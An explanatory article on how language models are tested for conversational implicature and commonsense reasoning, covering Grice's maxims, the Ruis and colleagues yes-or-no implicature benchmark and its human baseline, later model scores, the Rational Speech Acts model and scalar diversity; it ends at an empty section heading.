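# Commonsense and pragmatic reasoning failures in language models: how implicature and context are tested

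## What is said, what is meant, and the everyday knowledge between them

Pragmatics is the study of how people use words in context to convey meaning, including meaning the words leave out. Commonsense reasoning is the use of ordinary knowledge about the world to draw conclusions and decide what to do. People infer unstated meaning and use ordinary knowledge in almost every conversation, mostly without noticing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text, and researchers have built many tests to find out whether they can do the same.

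One common failure is the literal reading, which takes the words at face value when the speaker meant something else. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) give an example from OpenAI's GPT-3 in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. When asked "Have you seen my phone?", the model replied, "Yes, I have seen your phone." This answers the literal question, but someone who asks it wants to find the phone, and a helpful person would have said where it was.

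### Grice's account

Most of the vocabulary for the gap between what is said and what is meant comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines two people discussing a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark states only that the friend has not been to prison, but the speaker is suggesting something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of man to give in to temptation. Grice called this suggestion an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it and the listener works out from the words and the context.

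Grice thought hearers can work out what a speaker means because conversation is a joint activity. His cooperative principle holds that speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The principle covers four groups of expectations, now usually called the Gricean maxims. Grice saw them as ordinary rules of sensible cooperation and found a parallel for each outside language.

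| Maxim | What listeners expect of a speaker | Grice's parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | As much information as the purpose requires, and no more | If I need four screws to mend a car, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six |
| Quality | Nothing the speaker believes false or lacks evidence for | If I need sugar for a cake, I do not expect salt |
| Relation | Relevance | If I am mixing ingredients, I do not expect a good book |
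| Manner | Clarity, brevity and order | I expect a helper to make plain what he is doing and to get on with it |

Speakers often break these maxims. A liar breaks one quietly and misleads people. Someone who says "my lips are sealed" openly declines to follow them. Sometimes two maxims clash. Suppose a man planning a trip asks where a friend lives, and his companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The man needs a more exact answer, so he concludes that his companion does not know the town and would have had to guess.

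Grice was most interested in flouting, where a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the listener cannot put it down to error or deceit. For example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and the letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader can reason that the teacher is not refusing to help, because he bothered to write, and that he must know more than this, because he taught the student. He also knows that the reader wants more. So he must be reluctant to write something down, most likely that the student is no good at philosophy.

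The other maxims work in the same way. Saying "X is a fine friend" of a man who has just betrayed a secret flouts Quality, and listeners take it as irony. If someone at a tea party insults an absent woman and another guest replies with a remark about the weather, the reply flouts Relation, and everyone understands that the subject is closed. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" instead of "sang" flouts Manner, and readers conclude that the singing was dreadful.

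Implicatures differ in how much they depend on context. The remark about prison suggests dishonesty only in its setting, so its implicature is particularised. A generalised implicature arises in most contexts. If I tell you that X is meeting a woman this evening, you will normally assume that she is not his wife, mother or sister. Similarly, "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do. This is a scalar implicature, in which using a weaker word suggests that a stronger one doesn't apply. Even generalised implicatures depend somewhat on context. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, somebody asks "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" and gets the reply "Some athletes smoke." The reply more naturally suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether the rest do.

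A speaker can also cancel an implicature, taking it back without contradicting herself, as in "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do." Context can cancel one too, for instance when everybody present knows that the speaker is understating things. Implicature differs from entailment and presupposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) illustrates with the knave who stole the tarts. An entailment has to be true if the sentence is true, so a speaker who says that the knave stole the tarts cannot consistently deny that he took possession of them. A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted, and it normally remains when the sentence is denied or turned into a question. A person who asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still assumes that there is a knave.

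Some well-known weaknesses of Grice's theory matter for testing. It explains implicatures after the fact better than it predicts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument from "some" to "not all" would work just as well from "some" to "not several", which hardly anyone means. Speakers also don't have to be cooperative to implicate something. A defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery can answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day, which conveys a "no" even though he may be trying to mislead the court. Relevance theory, a later rival, replaces the maxims with a single principle of efficient communication. Grice himself accepted that several explanations of a remark may fit equally well, which leaves its implicature partly open. His theory therefore supplies useful terms and a plausible account of the reasoning,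 but no procedure for finding the correct answer to a test item, so researchers have to get those answers from people.

### A party and a job

Grice listed what a listener needs to work out an implicature: the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, and "other items of background knowledge". A great deal depends on this background knowledge. In an example that Ruis and colleagues use, Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan says, "I have to work." Getting from his words to his meaning takes four steps.

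1. The literal content is that Juan has an obligation to work. He has not mentioned the party, or even Friday.
2. Esther assumes that the reply is relevant. He is answering her question, so the work must bear on whether he can come, and it presumably falls at the same time.
3. She knows an everyday fact: a person who is at work on Friday night cannot also be at a party somewhere else.
4. She concludes that the answer is no.

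The conclusion reverses if Esther is holding the party at the restaurant where Juan waits tables and both of them know it. The question and reply are word for word the same, but "I have to work" now suggests that Juan will be there, though working. Only the third step has changed, since the words still mean the same thing and we still assume that he is being relevant.

A minimal pair is two test items that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right answer changes. This pair shows why a test of implicature is nearly always also a test of common sense. If a model gets the first version wrong, it may have missed the connection between question and reply, or it may have missed the fact about work and parties, and a researcher can't tell which from that answer alone. A right answer can also mislead, because people so often use "I have to work" to turn down an invitation that a model could pick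 "no" from the phrase alone, without considering where the party is. The second version reveals that shortcut, because a model relying on it would wrongly answer "no" again.

### Knowledge that people leave out

In *ConceptNet* (2004), which describes a large database of everyday facts, Liu and Singh define commonsense knowledge as the millions of basic facts and understandings that most people possess, such as that lemons are sour, or that someone may be unhappy with you if you forget their birthday. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) divides this knowledge into kinds, including physical (a car is heavier than an apple), social (people are happy to receive gifts) and temporal (an egg cooks faster than a cake bakes). *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes commonsense reasoning as the ability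 to use everyday knowledge effectively to reach everyday goals. On that description, a person has to use the fact that doors have knobs to get through a door, as well as be able to recite it.

Most of this knowledge is defeasible, meaning it describes the usual case and allows exceptions. People who lose their jobs are generally upset, but someone who hated the job may be delighted, as Liu and Singh note. The fact about work and parties is also defeasible, which is why the detail about the restaurant could overturn it.

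The boundary between common sense and general knowledge is less clear. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) count "Mountains are high" as common sense, but not the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States. The two features that best separated the categories in their study were whether people can acquire the knowledge through their own experience, and whether it is only a mutual belief. They also quote an opposing view from the researcher Davis, that the boundaries are so vague that making them precise would be wasted effort. The distinction hardly matters for the party example, but it matters much more when a benchmark with "commonsense" in its name asks about electrons.

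People rarely write this knowledge down, largely because a cooperative speaker does not tell listeners what they already know (Grice's maxim of Quantity). Do and colleagues quote Douglas Lenat, who began the Cyc project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, as saying that stating such facts to another person would probably be "confusing or insulting". One of his examples was "You have to be awake to eat."

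Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured what they call reporting bias, the mismatch between the world and its description in text. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, and "was late" outnumbered "was on time" by roughly fifteen to one. In their view, people do not state some facts at all, such as that an object can't be in two places at once (the fact Esther needed) or that you can't grab something out of reach.

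The same habit shapes what people write about pictures. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, observe that someone captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will then fall. They argue that collecting more captions does not solve the problem, because people keep leaving out the same things. People also leave things out when they ask for help. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) explains why advice can go wrong using the example of a refugee without papers who asks how to treat a burn but never mentions the legal status that limits her options.

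Gordon and Van Durme point out that text often implies common sense without stating it. Someone who says "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is worth saying only because dropped glasses usually break. A system that learns from text therefore has evidence of common sense, though much of it is indirect and skewed toward the unusual.

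### Language models and their tests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". To write a reply, the program picks a next token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A text's probability measures how well it fits the patterns of the training text, not how likely the event it describes is to happen. Reporting bias makes these two differ. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that written language mentions likely events too rarely and unlikely ones too often.

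Likelihood scoring tests a model without asking it a question, by comparing the probabilities it gives to two candidate texts. Ruis and colleagues wrote out the party exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes". The two versions are identical up to the last word, so the comparison depends only on the probability of that word. A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.03 and "yes" 0.01 passes, even though it puts most of its probability on other words. This makes the method more lenient than asking the model for an answer and marking it. Outside researchers can use the method only when the developer lets them see the probabilities.

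It also suits base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model may continue a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction-tuning changes this behaviour by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Developers often also train the model on human ratings of its replies.

A tester can also ask a model that follows instructions to write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In the party example, the model might write that Juan cannot be in two places on Friday night. In a reasoning mode, a model trained to reason at length does so before answering, whether or not the user asks. One model can therefore have several scores on the same items, depending on the prompt and the setting.

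A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a rule for scoring answers, that researchers use to compare models. *HEARSAYBENCH*, for instance, consists of 400 first-person messages asking for help. Many benchmarks include a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same items. For implicature, this baseline is usually a better standard than 100 percent, because people do not always agree about what a speaker meant.

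## Indirect answers to yes-or-no questions

Ruis and colleagues used the party exchange to explain their test of implicature in language models, released in 2022 and published in 2023. It has become the best-known test of its kind. Each item pairs a yes-or-no question with an indirect reply, and the model has to work out whether the reply means yes or no. Researchers still run the test, now usually under the name LUDWIG.

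The exchanges come from *Conversational Implicatures in English Dialogue*, a collection that George and Mamidi published in 2020 with a note of what each reply implies. Of its 1,001 entries, 718 have an implicature of yes or no. Ruis and colleagues randomly picked 600 of these for testing and kept the other 118 as examples to put in prompts. They wanted naturally occurring implicatures rather than ones generated for a test, although Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, list the collection among those drawn from film and television scripts.

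### How an item works

The test uses likelihood scoring, as in the party example. If the question is "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the two versions are:

- Esther asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and Juan responded "I wore gloves", which means no.
- Esther asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and Juan responded "I wore gloves", which means yes.

Call the coherent version x and the incoherent one x̂. The model passes if

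p(x) > p(x̂)

If c is the text that both versions share, then p(x) = p(c) × p(no | c) and p(x̂) = p(c) × p(yes | c). The factor p(c) cancels, so the test reduces to whether p(no | c) is greater than p(yes | c). The cancellation matters because p(c) is always tiny and varies enormously from item to item. If p(c) is 10⁻³⁰ here and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.02 and "yes" 0.05, the model fails, and it would still fail if the question were a thousand times more common in its training text.

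A model that leans toward "yes" regardless of the conversation will pass most of the items whose answer is yes and fail most of the others, even if it partly understands the replies. Yes-or-no items also test only part of what some replies imply. In another of Ruis and colleagues' examples, Esther asks "Can I use your stapler?" and Juan says "Here's the key to my office." A yes-or-no item could test whether a model understands that she may use the stapler, but not whether it understands that the stapler is in his office and that the office is locked.

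Wording can also affect a model's answers, so Ruis and colleagues put every item into six templates. Three were sentences like the ones above, and three were bare lists with headings such as "question", "response" and "meaning". A model's score is its average over the six.

The researchers could not use likelihood scoring for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not share the models' probabilities. Instead, they marked the answers these two models wrote. This method is harsher, but the two models also got extra help, because all six prompts told them to output only "yes" or "no", even if uncertain, while only three of the six gave the other models any such guidance. A model that puts nearly all its probability on those two words will get the same mark under either method, so the effect on GPT-4 was probably small. Still, part of any gap between GPT-4 and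 the older models could come from the change of method.

In a side experiment, Ruis and colleagues showed text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, both versions of an exchange at once and asked which was coherent. With five examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 64.0% when it chose between A and B, even though it could compare the two versions. It did little better when it had to repeat the whole sentence. The dialogues had not changed, so most of the drop must have come from how the question was asked.

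### How well people do

For the human baseline, twenty native English speakers recruited online each judged 150 items, so five people answered each test item. They all saw the same wording, one of the six. They averaged 86.2%, and individual scores ranged from 82% to 92%.

Wrong labels and ambiguous items in the dataset account for some of the missing 14 points. On 30 of the 600 items, at most one person in five chose the answer labeled correct. Ruis and colleagues reviewed these items and judged 18 of the labels to be wrong. In one, the reply to "Are you busy?" is "I'm drowning in work", and the label is "no". The other 12 had more than one reasonable reading, such as "Leave me alone!" in answer to "You don't remember them?"

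A perfect listener would therefore lose about three percentage points because of incorrect labels, and a model could score 100% only by reproducing those errors. At least three of the five participants agreed with the label on 530 items, so their majority vote would have scored about 88%. The test can measure little further improvement once a model scores in the high eighties.

### The results of 2022 and 2023

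Ruis and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by training: base models, models further trained on conversations (Meta's BlenderBot family), and two kinds of instruction-tuned models. For T0 and Flan-T5, annotators wrote one instruction per dataset, which was used with every example in it. For the last group, which included OpenAI's and Cohere's commercial models, each training example had its own instruction.

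| Training | Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | GPT-2 XL | 51.3% | 57.7% |
| | OPT, 13 billion parameters | 61.0% | 67.4% |
| | Cohere base, 52 billion | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| | GPT-3, 175 billion | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Conversations | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | T0, 11 billion | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| | Flan-T5, 11 billion | 60.8% | 61.7% |
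| One instruction per example | Cohere command, 52 billion | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| | text-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 79.7% |
| | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| People | | 86.2% | |

For each model, the table shows the size that did best with five examples. This slightly understates the performance of one group, because a much smaller Flan-T5, with 780 million parameters, reached 63.3% without examples. Even so, no model outside the last group came near the human average.

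The lowest scores are worse than they look. With five examples, the scores of BlenderBot and a smaller version of T0 added up to 100% for every type of item. For instance, BlenderBot got 76.1% on one type where T0 got 23.9%, and neither score changed with the prompt wording. Almost certainly, one model gave the same answer to every item and the other always gave the opposite answer. If so, BlenderBot's overall score of 53% is the share of test items whose correct answer is the one it always gave, and the baseline for this test should be 53% rather than 50%.

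### What the examples in the prompt did

Cohere's tuned model scored 60.2% with no examples and 72.8% with one. A single example is unlikely to have taught it to understand implicature. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the example showed the model what kind of answer to give. To test this, they labelled the examples "yes" or "no" at random. If the model had been learning from the examples how replies relate to questions, the false labels should have misled it.

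Random labels made almost no difference to the models tuned with varied instructions. With five examples, Cohere's model scored 73.5% with random labels and 75.4% with correct ones, and text-davinci-001 scored 73.4% and 74.5%. These differences are within the normal variation between prompts, so these models evidently had the ability already and needed to be shown the format. With random labels, GPT-3 dropped from 68.7% to 64.7% and Cohere's base model from 65.1% to 60.5%, so the base models must also have been learning something from the content of the examples.

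The items were also checked for shortcuts. Given only the question, GPT-4 scored about 49% without examples and 54% with five, so the questions alone don't reveal the answers. Given only the reply, it scored 65.5% with five examples. A reply like "Do fish swim?" means yes to almost any question, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. But it does mean that some items test knowledge of stock phrases more than the ability to connect a reply to the question.

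### Why some items were harder

Ruis and colleagues sorted 217 of the test items by type, including 47 generalised implicatures and 94 particularised ones. In a typical generalised item, the question is "You know all these people?" and the reply is "Some." The listener only needs to know that "some" usually suggests "not all." In a particularised item, someone asks "Want to stay for a nightcap?" and hears "I've gotta get up early." The listener has to know that people who have to get up early don't usually want to stay up drinking. Each particularised item depends on a different fact, so there is no single pattern to learn.

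GPT-4 without examples got 89.9% of the generalised items and 71.6% of the particularised items right. People scored 92.2% and 83.2%, a gap about half as wide. The comparison is less reliable for weaker models because about three-quarters of the generalised items appear to have the same answer, so a model strongly biased toward that answer would score well on them without understanding them.

Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed GPT-4's gap with humans. Ruis and colleagues wrote five worked examples by hand, each reasoning from the reply to its meaning, and asked the model to do the same. GPT-4's score on particularised items rose to 81.6%, from 72.0% with thirty ordinary examples, and its overall score reached 86.5%, level with the human average. But the technique lowered text-davinci-001's score by about seven points and GPT-3's by about eight. Cohere's smaller base model fell to 29% because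 it often failed to finish with a yes or a no.

The prompt also gave the model Grice's theory. It told the model to assume that the speaker was cooperative, and most of the worked examples repeated that her response must therefore be relevant to the question. GPT-4 scored 86.5% with this guidance, which people did not get.

Models kept getting wrong an item in which A asks, "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" and B replies, "You can't rely on it." The dataset's answer is yes, because there is a bus, though it may not come. With five ordinary examples, GPT-4 got this wrong in all six templates. With chain-of-thought prompting, it was right in five of them, reasoning that B "must be implying that there is a bus" which may not be dependable. In a similar item, a shop sells calculators but has run out. In both items, the reply sounds discouraging although the literal answer is yes, and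 without the reasoning step GPT-4 seems to have relied on the tone.

I'd-rather-not readings like these are also where the labels are most open to dispute, though.

A traveller with a train to catch might well take "You can't rely on it" as advice to find another way. In a third item, Cathy is unhappy with her new roommate, and someone asks a friend, "Did you ask her why?" The friend replies that she tried to find out but "could not pin it down". The label is yes. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's agreement with that label to all six templates, but only two of the five people agreed with it.

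### Did varied instructions make the difference?

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the important factor was instruction-tuning with a separate instruction for each example. They tested ten models trained this way, from two companies, and as far as they could tell, this training was the main thing those models shared that the others lacked. They suggested that it makes the ability to interpret indirect answers appear in smaller models because it adds variety, with each example being in effect a new task.

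OpenAI had not published its models' sizes or exact training method, so the models could have done better for some other reason, such as better data. Ruis and colleagues accepted that they could not be certain of the cause without a controlled experiment.

Ruis and colleagues' best reply was to compare Cohere's 52-billion-parameter base model with a tuned version of it, which they say differed only in instruction-tuning. With one example in the prompt, tuning raised the score from 63.0% to 72.8%, and with five, from 65.1% to 75.4%. Without examples, it added less than two points, well within the variation between prompts. They attribute the small gain to the tuned model's poor balance between "yes" and "no" before it had seen the format, and the experiment with random labels fits that explanation.

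This is good evidence that Cohere's tuning helped, but much weaker evidence that the variety of instructions was the reason, because there was no third version of the model tuned on the same data with one instruction per dataset. Size does not explain the difference from T0 and Flan-T5, since Cohere's tuned 6-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% with five examples and beat both of those 11-billion-parameter models. But those models also came from different developers and were trained on different data. Separating these causes takes the kind of controlled training study that other researchers ran later.

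### Extrapolating to human level

Ruis and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people. With five examples, GPT-3 improved from 62.4% at 6.7 billion parameters to 68.7% at 175 billion, or about 0.04 points per billion. Cohere's tuned model improved from 68.6% at 6 billion to 75.4% at 52 billion, or about 0.15 points per billion. Extending each linear trend to the human score of 86.2% gives 642 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 125 billion for Cohere's model.

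Each of these lines rests on only two points, which can't show whether the trend is straight. Researchers often plot performance against the logarithm of model size, because each doubling tends to help by a similar amount. Plotted that way, the same points would instead put human level at about 1.6 trillion parameters for Cohere's model and over a quadrillion for GPT-3. Larger models also didn't always do better. Meta's OPT scored 67.4% at 13 billion parameters and 63.9% at 175 billion. Cohere's tuned model improved faster with size than GPT-3 over the range tested, but the figures can't be used to predict the size at which either would have reached human level.

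### The earlier BIG-bench version

BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by many research groups, had already used the same dialogues from George and Mamidi's collection in an implicature task. The task's contributors kept only yes-or-no questions, removed items they considered ambiguous, and then removed more until half of the answers were yes and half were no, which left 492 items.

Ruis and colleagues thought that dropping the ambiguous items defeated the purpose. Every implicature is ambiguous to some degree, since the speaker has not said what she means, and people usually work it out anyway. One discarded item pairs the question "Can you lend me hundred dollars?" with the reply "Is this supposed to be some kind of a joke?" The reply doesn't literally refuse, yet everyone in their study understood it as a no. Ruis and colleagues preferred to keep such items and use the human baseline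 to identify the ones that were too vague.

The discarded items were harder. Of the 600 items in Ruis and colleagues' test set, 411 also appear in the BIG-bench version. People scored 92.8% on those and 71.9% on the other 189, so testing a model only on the easier items would overstate its ability. Ruis and colleagues also doubted BIG-bench's human baseline, because the gap between the average rater (about 82%) and the best (100%) seemed suspiciously wide for such an easy set.

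Their criticism goes a little too far in treating all 189 missing items as ambiguous, because the contributors say they removed some only to balance the answers. There is also some reason to leave out an item like "Have you finished sight-seeing?" with the reply "Sorry. I should've come to see you first." The label is "yes", but people in the study struggled with it, and a model that chooses "no" has not clearly misunderstood anything.

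The BIG-bench results also cast doubt on the claim about instruction-tuning. PaLM, a Google base model, scored 64.4% on that task without examples but 91.7% with two, nearly the same as people on the shared items. Ruis and colleagues had no access to PaLM and expected its score to be an overestimate. But even if it had scored 91.7% on the 411 shared items and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 79% on their full test, ten points above the best base model in their study. Models trained only to predict text may therefore have been better at implicature than GPT-3's results suggested.

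### Scores in late 2026

Small open models can now come within a few points of the human average. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, ran Ruis and colleagues' prompts on Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 79.7% with reasoning off, 82.0% with reasoning on, and 84.0% with reasoning cut off after 512 tokens. The model has 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of either extrapolated figure.

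Including examples in the prompt helped most models in 2022 but made Qwen3-8B perform worse. With thirty examples, its score fell to 67.6% with reasoning off and 78.7% with reasoning on. A comparison that gave every model the same thirty examples would therefore understate Qwen3-8B's ability.

Reasoning does not always help on these items. In a separate multiple-choice version, Kou and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3-32B scored 83.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. GPT-5 scored about six points higher with high reasoning effort than with minimal effort, but on so few items that the difference could be chance.

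The highest recent score is 85.8%, by Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash on all 718 dialogues in Cao and colleagues' tests, with its built-in reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. The human score of 86.2% comes from 600 of those dialogues and a different prompt, so the 0.4-point gap is not meaningful. The dialogues have also been public since 2020, and Kou and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on older test sets like this one.

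## From "some" to "not all"

Many dialogues in Ruis and colleagues' test depend on a particular everyday fact, so a wrong answer can have more than one cause. Scalar implicature is easier to control. If Mary says that she ate some of the cookies, we infer that she did not eat all of them, and we need to know almost nothing about Mary or cookies to infer this. Linguists say that a weaker word like "some" and a stronger one like "all" form a scale, as do "good" and "excellent", or "warm" and "hot".

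Researchers can test the inference from "some" to "not all" by changing only the word "some" and keeping the rest of the sentence. They can also put "some" and "all" into hundreds of new sentences, which reduces the risk that a model saw the items in training, and compare the model's answers with results from many experiments on people.

### A listener who reasons about a speaker

The Rational Speech Acts model expresses Grice's account mathematically. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested it with a game. People saw three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". The word fits two of them, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one, so the blue square is the better bet.

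*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives a formula for each of the model's three parts. In the formulas, u is what the speaker says, s is a possible state of the world, and P(s) is how probable the listener thought that state was beforehand. ∝ means "proportional to", so we scale the results to add up to 1.

A literal listener takes the word at face value:

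L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Here ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in state s and 0 if it is false.

A speaker picks words by how well they would inform that literal listener:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the penalty for saying u, such as the effort of a long phrase. The rationality parameter, α, sets how strongly the speaker favours the most useful word. If C(u) is zero for every u, the right-hand side is L₀(s | u) raised to the power α.

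Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons back from the word to the state that would have led the speaker to choose it:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Suppose there are only two states, which are equally probable. In one, Mary ate some but not all of the cookies, and in the other she ate them all. The only words available are "some" and "all", with no penalty for using either. With α set to 1, the calculation goes as follows.

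1. "Some" is literally true in both states, so the literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only if she ate them all, so that state gets a probability of 1.
2. If cookies are left, "all" is false and the speaker has to say "some". If none are left, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3.
3. The pragmatic listener hears "some" and compares 1 with 1/3. The probability that cookies are left is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

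When α is 4, the weight of "some" in the second state falls to (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The speaker then says "some" with probability 1/17, and the listener's confidence in "not all" rises to 17/18. Even a speaker who chose at random between the true words would raise that confidence from 1/2 to 2/3, because she would sometimes say "all" in the second state.

The listener's prior beliefs also matter. Suppose he knows that Mary nearly always finishes the cookies, and gives a probability of 9/10 to her having eaten them all. With α at 1 and the literal listener unchanged, he compares 1/10 × 1 with 9/10 × 1/3, so "not all" has a probability of only 1/4. He still thinks she probably ate them all, but hearing "some" has made "not all" two and a half times as probable. Scontras and colleagues make the general point that a listener can draw a pragmatic inference and still believe the opposite.

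The speaker's knowledge matters too. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank describe an experiment in which a speaker says that some of the letters had checks inside. People interpreted this differently depending on whether the speaker had opened all the letters. A version of the model that allows for an uncertain speaker predicted these differences.

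In the original game, people's bets as listeners had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's predictions, where 1 would be a perfect match. This slightly overstates the fit, because in some cases the model allowed only one answer. Without predictions of 0 or 100 percent, the correlation was 0.87, which is still high.

A weakness is that someone has to list what the speaker could have said. Suppose she can also say "some but not all", with no penalty for the extra words. If cookies are left, she now says plain "some" only 1/3 of the time, as often as when none are left. The listener's probability returns to 1/2 and the implicature disappears. Penalizing the longer phrase restores it. Goodman and Frank list the source of these alternatives as an open question. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) note in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*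 that researchers often write the alternatives by hand. They tried having language models propose them instead. The language models proposed suitable alternatives but were less good at judging them by formal criteria.

### Scalar diversity

With these settings, the calculation for "good" and "excellent" is the same as for "some" and "all", and also gives 3/4. But people infer "not all" from "some" much more readily than "not excellent" from "good". *What could have been said?*, by Ronai and Xiang, reports that across 43 pairs tested by van Tiel and colleagues in 2016, the rate at which people drew such inferences ranged from 4% to 100%. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity.

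Ronai and Xiang ran a similar experiment with 60 pairs and analysed the answers of 40 people. Each person read a remark such as "Mary: The movie is good" and answered yes or no when asked whether they would conclude that Mary thought it was not excellent. A "yes" counted as drawing the inference. The question mentions "excellent", so it may prompt people to consider a word they would not otherwise have thought of.

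One explanation for the variation is that some stronger alternatives come to mind more easily than others. If the speaker in the worked example thought of the stronger word only three times in ten, and otherwise just used the weaker one, the probability of the inference would fall from 3/4 to 5/9. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this explanation in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*. They used language models to estimate how expected each stronger word was, and people drew the inference more often when the stronger word was more expected.

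Ronai and Xiang argue that listeners are also unsure whether the speaker means to rule the stronger word out. They tried to remove both uncertainties. To show which alternative mattered, they put the question "Is the movie excellent?" before the statement. To rule out stronger alternatives, they added "only", as in "The movie is only good". Each change made the inference more common. With both, people drew it almost every time, and the differences between word pairs nearly disappeared.

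Even with "some", a preceding question can greatly change how often people infer "not all". Ronai and Xiang cite an experiment by Zondervan and colleagues in which people read "Some pizzas were delivered." They inferred "not all" 43% of the time when the sentence answered "Were all pizzas delivered?" and 7% of the time when it answered "Were some pizzas delivered?" The rest of the sentence also matters. *Scalar implicature rates vary within and across adjectival scales* (Aparicio and Ronai, 2025) reports variation even for a single pair of adjectives. A human rate measured for a pair of words in one sentence and setting therefore may not carry over to others.

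Scalar diversity provides a harder test than "some" and "all" alone, because to match people a model has to draw the inference often for some pairs and rarely for others. A model that always drew it would look good on "some" but differ from people on "warm".

### Early tests

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMPPRES, an early test for language models with more than 25,000 automatically generated pairs of sentences. A model had to decide whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or left it open. If the first is "Jo ate some of the cake" and the second is "Jo didn't eat all of the cake", a strictly logical reader says the first leaves the second open, while a pragmatic reader says the first supports it. Jeretič and colleagues gave every such item both labels and counted how often a model followed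 each.

The best model tested was a version of Google's BERT, trained further on a large set of everyday inferences. On "some" and "all", 55% of its answers were pragmatic, 36% were logical, and 9% were neither. It had probably not learned the pragmatic reading from the extra training, which contained very few clear examples. But it treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and likewise "or" and "and". A model that does not treat "excellent" as stronger than "good" has no basis for inferring "not excellent" from "good", so most of the test could not show whether BERT would have drawn the inference.

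By 2024 the strongest models handled the meanings of scalar adjectives well, but their inferences still did not match people's. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) collected 152 adjective items from three human experiments and counted "yes" as correct for the 37 where at least half the participants had drawn the inference. GPT-4 was the best model overall at placing adjectives on the right scale, yet it answered "no" to at least 90% of the items. On a measure that gives the two answers equal weight, it scored 0.695, compared with 0.816 for Google's far smaller Flan-T5-xxl and about 0.43 for answering "no" every time.

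The comparison somewhat favoured Flan-T5, because Lin and colleagues reported the best of three ways of turning its probabilities into answers and could not do this for GPT-4. But GPT-4's explanations suggest a real difference from people. Asked whether "It is likely" implies "not certain", it replied that "likely" did not explicitly rule out certainty. This is logically correct, and the question asked whether one would "conclude" something, which can sound like a request for a logical deduction. Most people took it as a question about what Mary meant.

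### Reading probabilities or asking a question

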